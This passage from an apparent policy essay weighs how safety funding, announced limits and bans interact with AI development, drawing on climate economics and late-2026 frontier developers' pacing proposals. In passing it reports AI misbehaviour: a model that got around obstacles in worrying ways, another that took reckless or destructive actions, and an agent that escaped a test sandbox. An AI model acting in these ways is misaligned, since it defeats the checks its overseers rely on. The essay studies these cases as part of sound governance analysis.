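Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share a safety result until it reduces the risk substantially, or work on making the weaker version safer. The second suggestion seems better, because nobody knows which row of the table describes the world, and researchers who keep their results secret can't build on each other's work. The model hasn't been tested on real races, and it describes states seeking an advantage over each other, whereas companies have customers who may leave after a small accident.

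### Safeguards as permission to release

In their safety frameworks, companies similarly commit to having certain safeguards before they release a model with certain dangerous abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the level at which company policy required them. Without those protections, the policy would have been an obstacle to the release.

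A developer may limit a model's release when the safeguards aren't ready, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave the model to selected partners for defending software but withheld it from the public, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The framework didn't require Anthropic to withhold it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, says the company was developing the safeguards it would need to release later models generally. If funding had helped finish those safeguards a year earlier, general release would presumably have come earlier too.

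Whether that counts as a rebound depends on what the developer would have done without the safeguards. If it would have waited, releasing the model earlier offsets some of the safety gained, but if it would have changed its policy and released the model anyway, the full gain remains. The second case is plausible because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

An earlier release can also expose people to dangers that the safeguards were not designed to stop. A filter that blocks questions about viruses may make the release possible, but it will not stop an agent from deleting a company's files.

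### The best-aligned model with the greatest risk

In its system card, Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had trained, by essentially all available measures. According to a passage reproduced in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a LessWrong post, the model also "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model Anthropic had released. These comparisons are only with Anthropic's own models, and the company still judged the overall risk to be very low.

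Anthropic explains the apparent contradiction by comparing the model to a mountain guide, in a passage quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A careful, experienced guide can put clients in more danger than a careless beginner, presumably because clients will follow the expert up a much harder mountain.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was more capable than any earlier Claude model and that people let it work more autonomously. It could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, and it sometimes got around obstacles in worrying ways. Anthropic considers serious harm very unlikely when people closely review a model's work, and more likely when the model works like a senior employee with little oversight.

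A rough formula shows how the risk can rise while behaviour improves:

Expected harm = failures per task × unsupervised tasks × harm per failure

If a new model fails a tenth as often, but people give it four times as many unsupervised tasks and each failure does five times as much damage, the expected harm doubles.

This may not be risk compensation, though it resembles it. People give a model harder work because it is more capable, and they might have done so even if its alignment hadn't improved. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, likewise expected a more capable model to get more responsibility and less active supervision. Mythos Preview is therefore good evidence that better alignment can coincide with higher risk, but only weak evidence that it caused the increase.

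Researchers could separate the two by giving people equally capable agents, truthfully telling some of them that their agent rarely misbehaves, and counting how often each group checks the work. The experiment would be cheap, and governments that fund safety research should want the result. It is reasonable to check a safer agent less, since there is less to find. The danger is that people reduce their checking faster than the agent improves, or trust an agent that only seems well behaved.

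Alignment also doesn't necessarily improve with every model. Anthropic later rated Claude Mythos 5 as slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview, though better aligned than most earlier Claude models, and it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Users who had learned to supervise Mythos Preview less would have had reason to supervise more closely again.

### Why extra use can be worth having

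Most rebounds are partial, and people usually gain from the extra use. For example, someone with a more efficient air conditioner may run it longer and have a cooler home. Gillingham and colleagues therefore regard rebound as a benefit of efficiency policy unless it severely harms others, and they think policies to suppress it are likely to do more harm than good.

The same is true of much AI use. In the example above, a 50% fall in risk per use leaves people with 28% more of a service they value and 36% less total risk. A government that tried to prevent the extra use would give up a benefit to address a risk that the safeguard had already reduced. Wider use can also make the world safer, as when Anthropic's partners use Mythos Preview to find and fix security flaws.

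The exception for severe costs matters much more in AI than in air conditioning. Suppose each extra use of a system is worth $1 to the user beyond its price and has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster. If the disaster would cost other people $100 million, the expected harm is 10 cents per use, and the extra use is worthwhile. If it would cost them $10 billion, the expected harm is $10 per use, and each extra use makes society worse off even though the user benefits.

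Safeguards for ordinary products probably belong in the first group, and governments can subsidize them without worrying much about rebound. For systems that could cause a catastrophe, governments could subsidize safety on the condition that developers limit the systems' autonomy or get the risk per use below a set level before release.

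## Whether announced limits speed up the activity they target

A government that funds safety first and promises limits later gives companies years of notice. Economists worry that owners of coal and oil who get such notice will sell as much as they can before the limit arrives. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this the green paradox in *Public policies against global warming* (2008). It applies to subsidies too, because the promise of a cheap substitute also gives oil producers a reason to sell early.

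### Selling oil now or later

The owner of an oil field can sell a barrel today and invest the money, or leave the barrel in the ground and sell it later. Waiting pays only if the price of oil rises at least as fast as the invested money would grow. If owners expect a lower price later, they sell more now. The extra sales push down today's price until selling now and selling later are equally profitable again.

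Suppose the owners have 100 barrels between them and extraction costs nothing. They can sell in two periods about ten years apart, and money invested in the first grows by 50% by the second. In each period the price in dollars is 100 minus the number of barrels sold. The owners will sell 60 barrels now at $40 and 40 barrels later at $60. No owner gains by selling at a different time, since $40 invested now grows to $60 by the second period.

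The government then promises a tax of $25 per barrel in the second period. If the owners kept to their plan, they would earn only $35 after tax on each later barrel, but they could get $60 by selling it today and investing the money. So they bring sales forward until they sell 70 barrels now at $30 and 30 barrels later at $45 after tax. The promised tax increases early oil use by a sixth and leaves the total unchanged.

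The numbers are the same if the government instead promises electric cars that will reduce what buyers pay for each later barrel by $25. Sinn's list of policies that could backfire includes wind and solar power, home insulation and even nuclear fusion.

What brings sales forward is that the policy gets tougher over time, as the same example shows with other amounts:

| Taken off the price now | Taken off the price later | Barrels sold now | Barrels sold later |
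|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 60 | 40 |
| $0 | $25 | 70 | 30 |
| $10 | $15 | 60 | 40 |
| $25 | $25 | 55 | 45 |

In the third row, the burden grows at the same rate as invested money, so the owners have no reason to change their plans. In the last row, the full burden starts immediately, and early sales fall.

The total stays at 100 barrels only because the example assumes extraction is free. A barrel that costs $50 to extract is worth selling at $60 but not at $45, so with realistic costs the promise would also leave some oil in the ground. Sinn thought this effect might be tiny for oil, because extraction cost only about 15% of the price in 2006. It should matter more for coal, which nobody expects to run out soon. *Green Expectations* (Lemoine 2013) models mines whose costs rise as they use up the easy deposits. When the model has only one fuel, an expected limit raises emissions at first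 but lowers them overall.

### Three tests with coal and oil

*Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) tested the theory on the Acid Rain Program, a US cap on sulphur dioxide from power plants. The program became law in November 1990, but the cap didn't apply to the first 263 generating units until January 1995. If the theory was right, coal should have become cheaper in between, and power plants should have burned more of it, especially high-sulphur coal, which would soon be hard to sell.

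The price of coal did fall on the spot market, where plants buy outside their long-term contracts, and was about 9% lower in 1990–1992 than in the three years before. But plants facing the new cap didn't increase their coal use compared with other plants in the same states, most of which already had stricter rules. The exception was plants that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market, which increased their use by roughly 14 to 17% relative to other plants facing the cap. Most plants relied on contracts that lasted around ten years, so they could hardly take advantage of the lower price. Plants didn't switch to dirtier coal either, and they bought cleaner coal on the spot market.

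The results on coal use are more convincing than the result on price. Di Maria and colleagues compared plants with each other to measure use, but they could only compare prices before and after the law, so something other than the law may have made coal cheaper.

Lemoine studied a proposed cap on American greenhouse gas emissions that never became law. The House of Representatives passed the cap in the Waxman-Markey bill in 2009, and the Senate worked on a similar bill. In April 2010, Senator Lindsey Graham withdrew from the Senate talks just before the bill's planned unveiling. If the expected cap had been holding down the price of coal, the price should have risen when he withdrew, and it did, by $1.30 a ton.

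In the published version, Lemoine (2017) attributes the rise mainly to storage, presumably because coal became worth storing again once people expected to be able to burn it later. Lemoine estimates that the Senate's efforts may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by April 2010. That is about three hours of the world's current fossil emissions, but because the bill failed, no later cut offset it.

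Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, point out that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill was unfolding in the same week, so it is hard to isolate the effect of Graham's exit. They used 20 months of daily changes instead. A betting market gave odds on the United States adopting a cap-and-trade system by the end of 2010, and they compared changes in these odds with the price of oil for delivery up to two years ahead. Going from no chance of a law to certainty lowered the oil price by about 3.4%. By a common estimate of how buyers respond to price, that means 2% more oil use worldwide before the cap took effect. (An earlier version of Norman and Schlenker's paper gave 2 to 4%.)

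They checked several other explanations. If traders had only feared that the law would slow the economy, copper and aluminium should have become cheaper too, but neither reacted significantly. Changes in the odds didn't explain the previous day's oil price. Oil inventories also tended to fall along with the price, whereas weak demand usually makes them grow. The main weakness is the betting market, which had so few trades that Lemoine had avoided using it.

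All three studies find that fossil fuel prices move in the direction Sinn predicted. The evidence that people burned more fuel is weaker. Only Di Maria and colleagues observed coal use directly, and they found an increase in just one group of plants. Two of the studies also concern the same American climate effort, so they aren't independent. The effects are also small compared with what a limit can achieve. Waxman-Markey would have raised oil use by about 2% for a few years, but it aimed to cut American emissions by 83% by 2050. The green paradox is therefore a good reason to give companies less notice of limits, but not to abandon them.

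There is less evidence that promised technology has the same effect. Norman and Schlenker found that oil prices fell in months when newspapers wrote more about international climate talks, but that coverage of renewable energy policy made no significant difference. They suggest that two effects may cancel out. Cheap renewables threaten future oil sales, but traders may also take a subsidy as a sign that the government won't impose a limit, which would reassure oil producers.

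### What AI companies can secure before a deadline

Sinn's argument depends on the fact that a barrel of oil sold today can't be sold again tomorrow. Selling access to an AI model doesn't use the model up, and newer models quickly make it obsolete, so its developer already wants to sell as much as possible right away. A promised limit, or a promised substitute such as Bengio's Scientist AI, therefore gives the developer little reason to sell faster.

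An expected limit could even slow AI development. Norman and Schlenker cite Ryan Kellogg's work, in which oil producers who expect demand to disappear over 75 years may stop investing in new wells because the wells wouldn't pay off. A data centre also takes years to earn back its cost, so a company that expects a limit on training has less reason to build one.

A deadline can cause a rush even without a finite stock. Di Maria and colleagues mention a theoretical model in which people who expect future climate policy invest more beforehand, and the extra equipment adds to pollution. In AI, a company's incentive to rush depends on whether it can secure something before the deadline that remains valuable afterwards.

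Export controls on chips are one example. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia began selling Chinese customers versions that stayed just within the rules. According to press reports in August 2023, Chinese internet companies had ordered about $5 billion of these chips, partly because they feared that the rules would tighten. The rules did tighten that October, and since most of the order was for delivery in 2024, much of it presumably never arrived. Still, the chips that did arrive remained useful. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained the model it released in December 2024 on about 2,000 chips of a type that Nvidia could no longer sell to China.

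Nobody knows how many chips these companies would have bought without the threat of limits. ChatGPT had just increased demand for AI chips, and American companies were ordering them too.

An announced limit on buying chips makes stored chips more valuable, so people hoard them. The opposite happened with coal and oil, because an announced limit on burning them makes stockpiles less valuable. A limit on using chips for large training runs should therefore cause less hoarding than a limit on buying them, provided that governments can enforce it.

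### Europe's extra time for existing AI

A company can also secure an exemption. The EU's AI Act treats products already on the market more gently than new ones, in different ways for different rules:

| Rule | AI that gets extra time | How much extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | On the market before 2 August 2025 | Until 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | On the market before 2 August 2026 | Until 2 December 2026 |
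| Duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | On the market before 2 December 2027 | Generally until the design changes significantly |

The dates for general-purpose models come from the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved several other deadlines but apparently left these unchanged. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says developers of the older models don't have to retrain them if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify not doing so.

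A developer that released a model on 1 August 2025 thus got two more years to comply than one that waited a day. This doesn't seem to have mattered much to OpenAI, which released GPT-5 on 7 August. The extra time helps little if the developer of a frontier model will probably replace it within a year, and a company that plans to keep releasing models has to learn to comply anyway.

The exemption for high-risk systems gives companies a stronger incentive to release early. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an article by another law firm, Cuatrecasas, explains that if a company puts one unit on the market before the deadline, other units of the same type and model are also exempt. A company that sells hiring software therefore has a reason to release a version by December 2027 and avoid major changes afterwards.

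In the 1970s, the United States set strict sulphur standards for new coal plants but exempted existing ones. Owners then kept their old plants running longer, and emissions fell more slowly than the government had hoped. AI improves much faster than coal plants do, so keeping an old design means missing out on larger improvements. But customers may not mind keeping older versions of routine software that already work well enough.

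The July amendments also postponed the high-risk deadline, which had been 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Companies that expect such delays have less reason to rush a product out, but also less reason to prepare for the rules. The marking rule is better designed in this respect. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that new systems had to comply from 2 August, so releasing a system earlier gave a company only four more months to comply.

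### Building permits and published models

Proposed limits could also speed up data centre construction. A state that spends a year debating a moratorium gives companies a year to apply for permits. If the moratorium exempts projects that already have a permit, some companies will probably apply for sites they would otherwise have left for later. It would be hard to tell how much of the current construction this explains, because companies have already been building about as fast as they can get electricity and permits.

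Open-weight models are the most worrying case. Suppose a government announces that from next year, developers may not publish the parameters of models above a certain capability. A developer that wants to publish one has to do it this year, and the model stays available after the ban. Unlike in the oil example, where selling ten more barrels now meant selling ten fewer later, publishing a model early doesn't reduce what anyone can do with it later, so early publication adds to the total.

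### Computing power saved up during a pause

A limit can also delay activity until the limit no longer binds. In an example by Norman and Schlenker, an oil cap takes effect in 2050, and demand would have fallen below the cap on its own in 2110. The cap stops owners from selling some of their oil between those years, so they sell some of that oil before 2050 and some after 2110.

People who oppose pausing AI make a similar argument about computing power. If developers stop training larger models for a few years while companies keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods, the first training run after the pause can be much larger than the last one before it. This unused potential is called a computing overhang. OpenAI's Sam Altman argued in early 2023 that reaching powerful AI sooner could make progress more gradual, because less spare computing power would have built up. Christiano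 defended feedback training on the same grounds, arguing that avoiding it might have led to a more abrupt scale-up later.

Suppose the computing power used in the largest training run would grow fourfold a year without a pause. It would be 4 times as large after one year and 16 times as large after two. If developers paused for two years and chip production didn't change, they could then go straight to 16 times. They would be no further ahead than without the pause, but nobody would have had the chance to find problems in the intermediate model.

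The pause itself would reduce the overhang to some extent, because companies that can't train larger models need fewer chips. If the available computing power only doubled each year, the jump would be fourfold instead of 16-fold. But companies would still buy chips to run existing models, and they could use many of the same chips for training later.

A better reply is that a government can lift a limit in stages. It could allow a fourfold increase in the first year and another in the second, so that developers have to build and test the intermediate model. It could limit chips as well as training. Buterin's soft pause, which would switch off most chips and later switch them back on, would still need a gradual restart.

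Finally, a pause gives safety researchers and regulators time. If they use it well, they may handle a 16-fold jump after two years of preparation better than two fourfold jumps without any. If they mostly wait for new models to study, they may not. The overhang argument is therefore a serious objection to a short pause that covers only the largest training runs, particularly one that might end suddenly because a country breaks the agreement, but a much weaker objection to a lasting limit that governments relax in steps.

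### Giving companies less time to rush

The simplest way to prevent a rush is to make a limit take effect immediately. When the United States tightened its chip rules in October 2023, it first planned to give companies 30 days' notice. Six days after the announcement, it told Nvidia that the rules applied at once to its main AI chips, which left little time for last-minute deliveries.

Immediate limits are harder on companies that need time to comply. A government can reduce this problem by starting with a mild rule and tightening it slowly, as in the third row of the oil table, where a burden of $10 now and $15 later didn't bring any sales forward. For AI, it could immediately require developers to report large training runs and add stricter duties later. But a mild first step doesn't stop anyone from publishing a model or buying chips before the stricter duties take effect.

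Governments can also refuse to exempt existing models, or exempt them only briefly. If they want to protect companies that released a product in good faith, they can exempt only products released before the rule was first proposed, so that companies gain nothing by rushing out a product after hearing about the proposal.

Secrecy before the announcement helps too, but it works better for export rules, which officials can draft in private, than for laws that a parliament has to debate. Even then, people guess what is coming. Chinese companies placed their 2023 orders before the new rules came out, and Norman and Schlenker found that oil prices fell on the day newspapers reported that a Supreme Court justice seemed to favour climate regulation, months before the ruling. Rules drafted in secret may also contain mistakes that outside experts would have caught.

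A government that wants a public debate about limiting open-weight models could first impose a temporary hold on publishing the most capable ones. Otherwise, even a week's notice may give developers time to publish before the limit takes effect, because they can publish a finished model in an afternoon.

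## Many buyers of clean energy, few developers of frontier AI

Germany helped make solar panels cheaper for buyers everywhere without needing any other country's agreement. Those buyers didn't need a treaty to install them, and each panel could cut some emissions even if the neighbours never bought one. If a tenth of possible buyers refuse to install panels, the world loses roughly a tenth of the benefit.

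Even a country that opposes limits on emissions can make and install clean-energy technology. China refused binding emission targets for years and contributed to the collapse of the Copenhagen climate summit, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay on what AI safety can learn from the climate movement. China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined.

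Only a few companies decide whether to train or release a frontier model, and each watches the others. This makes subsidies for safety less effective than subsidies for solar panels, but it also makes limits easier to agree on and check.

### Why paying for safety may not change a developer's decision

Competition can make it difficult for a developer to commit to strict safety standards on its own, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). Suppose thorough testing costs $20 million and delays a release by three months, during which rivals take $1 billion of the developer's sales. If the government paid for all the testing, it would cover only about 2% of the developer's $1.02 billion total cost. If every developer had to wait three months, the developer would avoid most of the lost sales without a subsidy.

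In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computer environment for tests. The company said it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Making safety cheaper matters for precautions that don't slow a developer down. A company can add a classifier that raises its computing costs by 1% without worrying much about its rivals. But a subsidy does little to offset what a company loses by holding back a finished model.

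The developers who refuse to be careful also matter much more than the people who refuse to buy solar panels. In this invented example, five developers each have some chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of each other:

| What the developers do | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| All five accept a 2% risk | 9.6% |
| Four cut their risk to 0.2% and the fifth stays at 2% | 2.8% |
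| Four cut their risk to 0.2% and the fifth rushes ahead at 10% | 10.7% |
| All five cut their risk to 0.2% | 1.0% |

A subsidy that persuades four of the five developers to be more cautious is still very useful if the fifth carries on as before. But if the fifth uses their caution to get ahead, it can undo everything they achieved.

### Why a few developers are easier to limit

Climate change has billions of emitters, while AI has a handful of frontier developers and perhaps a dozen or two governments that matter. *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests this might make AI the more tractable problem, at least for now.

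Checking compliance should be easier too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing power is the best thing for governments to watch, because it is much harder to hide or copy than data and algorithms. Training a frontier model often takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Officials can measure computing power and deny chips to a developer that breaks the rules. A few companies dominate several steps in making the chips, so a government could track the chips from the start, for example through an international registry.

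Frontier AI has so few developers that outsiders can work inside each one, whereas far too many drivers and factory owners burn fossil fuel for each to have an inspector. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every frontier developer give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as some banks do with their supervisors.

However, the argument for restraint is harder to win with AI than with fossil fuels. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. But AI may bring very large benefits, and its developers are pursuing them.

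### Scoring frontier AI against past bans

Sandberg looked for patterns in which past technology bans worked. Bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong incentives to get it, and when many parties are involved.

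The examples in this table are Sandberg's, while the ratings for AI are judgements.

| What helps a ban work | Past example | Training a frontier model | Using a published open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, expensive, visible infrastructure | Nuclear weapons | Mostly yes, for now | No |
| Few people want the technology | Human reproductive cloning | No | No |
| A single point of decision and enforcement | Online gambling in the United States | Partly | No |

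The rating for infrastructure is getting weaker. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and in many cases far less. If a chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations keep 10,000 chips busy for about four months. That is a large project, but a run a tenth the size would need only 1,000 chips for the same time. A rule covering only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the year's Claude models.

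Strong demand clearly makes frontier AI much harder to ban than something like cloning, which hardly anybody wants. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion before it sold shares to the public. But controls have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, even though many governments have wanted them. Governments couldn't keep the science secret, so they restricted the materials and key components and put political pressure on each other. They could restrict AI chips in the same way.

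A 2006 law kept online gambling small in the United States by preventing banks and credit card companies from processing the payments, although it didn't stop online gambling altogether. Governments could control AI in a similar way through chip makers and data centres. No single government controls all of them, so at least the United States and China would have to agree.

Published models are more like encryption software. In the 1990s the American government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, and largely failed because people could easily copy the code. So limits on training frontier models have a decent chance of working, but there is very little chance of limiting a model once somebody has published it.

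Sandberg also finds that bans affect research and business more than they affect the technology itself, because researchers want funding and companies avoid lawsuits. Frontier developers are large companies with investors, so even an imperfect limit would probably slow them.

### How few developers there are

Counting only the companies at the front is too optimistic, because others are close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

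The true gap may be wider than three months. Some developers tune their open-weight models to popular tests, as LawZero suspected when it retrained the models. Closed developers also have better models they haven't released. Anthropic's recent figures include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the last scored well above the company's best public model.

The number of frontier developers is also growing. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) calls Meta's first model at the frontier alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three days later Meta published the 816 billion parameters of another model, Muse Spark Open. Despite its size, that model runs on two Mac Studios, which are desktop computers that anyone can buy.

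If governments stopped only the leading closed developers, open-weight models could catch up within three to seven months, assuming they kept improving at the same pace, though they might slow down if their developers have been learning from the leaders. A limit would therefore have to apply to the companies behind the best open-weight models too, several of them Chinese. That might still mean only a dozen or so companies, far fewer than any climate agreement has to cover.

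The number of people who can use a dangerous capability, however, grows as AI gets cheaper. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that regulators will find it harder to see this spread and to enforce rules against it. But leading developers usually encounter a new danger first, so *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) suggests that governments could require them to share what they learn. Everyone else would then have until the capability spreads to prepare. Six months is long enough to patch many known software flaws, but very little time to replace a hospital's computer systems.

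### Preparing society for AI that spreads

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this preparation should become a bigger part of AI policy. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them, and compares this to adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions.

Bernardi and colleagues mainly argue that a government regulating every model above a fixed level of capability would have to supervise more and more small organizations and perhaps eventually individuals, which they consider impractical and undesirable. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company called Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule covering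 only the most capable models at any given time would apply to fewer developers, but everyone else could still build models with dangerous capabilities that only the leading models used to have.

Safeguards don't solve this problem either. Some developers release models without them, and small teams can cheaply remove them from open-weight models. Models can also leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company began sharing it with researchers.

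Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three steps, which they illustrate with a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff and steal its secrets:

- **Avoid** the harmful use. The company can make it harder to find its employees' names and contact details.
- **Defend** against it. The company can warn staff about suspicious emails and give only a few people access to sensitive files.
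- **Remedy** the damage. The company can keep some false documents on its servers, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't trust them.

This also avoids making AI less useful. A model that refuses to discuss viruses is less helpful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

Adaptation shares the main advantage of solar power, which is that many people can adopt it separately. A water company can improve its computer security without OpenAI's permission, and if a subsidy makes the security tools cheaper, water companies in other countries can buy them too. The comparison is imperfect because attackers can look for the one company that hasn't improved its security, whereas a house without solar panels doesn't make the neighbours' panels less useful.

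Climate campaigners long neglected adaptation because it looked like giving up. Al Gore called faith in it "a kind of laziness" in 1992, though he had changed his mind by 2008. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that adaptation now gets 27% of climate finance. They want adaptation to AI to complement efforts to control AI models, and don't claim that it could replace them.

### Why light rules and good defences may not be enough

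Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that defensive technology can provide most of the protection against dangerous AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they examine a future in which governments regulate AI companies lightly, dangerous capabilities eventually reach terrorists, and everyone relies on defensive technology.

The threat of retaliation can deter countries with nuclear weapons from attacking each other, but it doesn't deter a suicidal terrorist, so the world would have to block each kind of attack. If there were five kinds of catastrophic attack and a 90% chance of developing an adequate defence against each, the chance of having all five defences would be 59% (0.9⁵). Barnett and Scher expect some weapons, especially biological ones, to be much easier to make than to stop. The defences would also have to arrive quickly and keep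 up with new weapons.

Defence against terrorists also does little to protect against the developers' own models. Barnett and Scher think light rules could work only if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. They see no way yet to ban misaligned AI while allowing more capable AI, because current methods can't reliably tell whether a model is misaligned.

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch", the ability to monitor and stop dangerous AI development, and eventually to use it for an international halt. They admit that a halt would be difficult to achieve, would delay AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy. Their case also depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. They consider extinction the likely result of continuing as now, but someone who expects smaller disasters could reasonably accept a few gaps in the defences. Even so, the argument that every defence has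 to work is a strong one against replacing limits entirely. It is much weaker against funding defence alongside limits, and Barnett and Scher themselves suggest monitoring orders for synthetic DNA, which could reduce some biological risks at little cost.

### What frontier developers proposed in late 2026

By the end of 2026, the heads of two leading developers were calling for limits themselves. In September, Amodei argued that companies had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. The plan had three steps:

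1. Each company admits embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on how fast they will advance. Amodei says some forms of this are legally challenging and need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. As Constantin reports, they argue that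 the rules must be shared so that careful developers don't fall behind. They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

Their suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four each time, its perplexity is 4. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's figures a week earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a better basis for limits than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

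On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on perplexity. Perplexity describes a model after the first stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text, so it leaves out whatever the model later gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text but had capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

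Developers could also cheat by raising a model's perplexity without making it much less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct words zero probability, but it could still be extremely capable. A subtler trick would be to make the model bad at predicting a few words. Suppose a model with a perplexity of 4 gives one word in every hundred a probability of one in a trillion instead of one in four. Its perplexity rises to about 5.2, though it may be almost as useful as before. Auditors would have to inspect the training methods and data to catch this.

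Larsen and colleagues also worry about an overhang of unused training methods, rather than unused chips, that a thief or a company that broke the agreement could exploit. They still support a limit on perplexity, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and governments or companies could improve it later. They would like it much more if it also restricted research into better training methods.

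A single number is easy to get around, so it makes sense to check several. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Embedded evaluators could check all three. A few developers that already publish some of these figures could realistically agree on such measures, even if they disagree about which one matters most.

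Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay, Amodei (2026) partly meets this objection by asking for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. An American law wouldn't bind the Chinese developers who are three months behind, and the steps with China that Amodei welcomes are a hotline for reporting incidents and encouragement of further cooperation.

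## Research agencies such as ARPA-E as a model for AI safety funding

Altman and Brockman want limits on frontier AI to loosen as safety methods improve. Developers will pay to improve the methods that make their products better, but governments need a way to find good ideas that no company will fund. One popular model is the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a US Energy Department agency that funds energy research too risky for most private investors. It is based on DARPA, the American military's research agency, and first received funding in 2009.

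### How ARPA-E picks and drops projects

Most science agencies ask outside experts to score proposals and then fund the highest-scoring ones. ARPA-E leaves much more of the choice to a programme director, usually a scientist or engineer who joins from a university or company for about three years. The director looks for a technical problem worth solving and discusses it with researchers at a workshop. The director then has to persuade sceptical colleagues to support a programme. The call for proposals sets numerical targets but lets applicants choose the method.

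Outside experts still review the proposals, but the director can recommend one they dislike. The researchers Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that directors tended to favour proposals on which the reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. Ranking by average score would have rejected many of these proposals.

After the award, directors agree on milestones with each team, check progress every few months, and can change a project's direction or end it early. Suppose ten projects each cost $1 million a year for three years. If the director stops the five worst after the first year, that saves $10 million, enough for three new projects of the same size. Separate advisers help the teams work out who might buy the finished technology.

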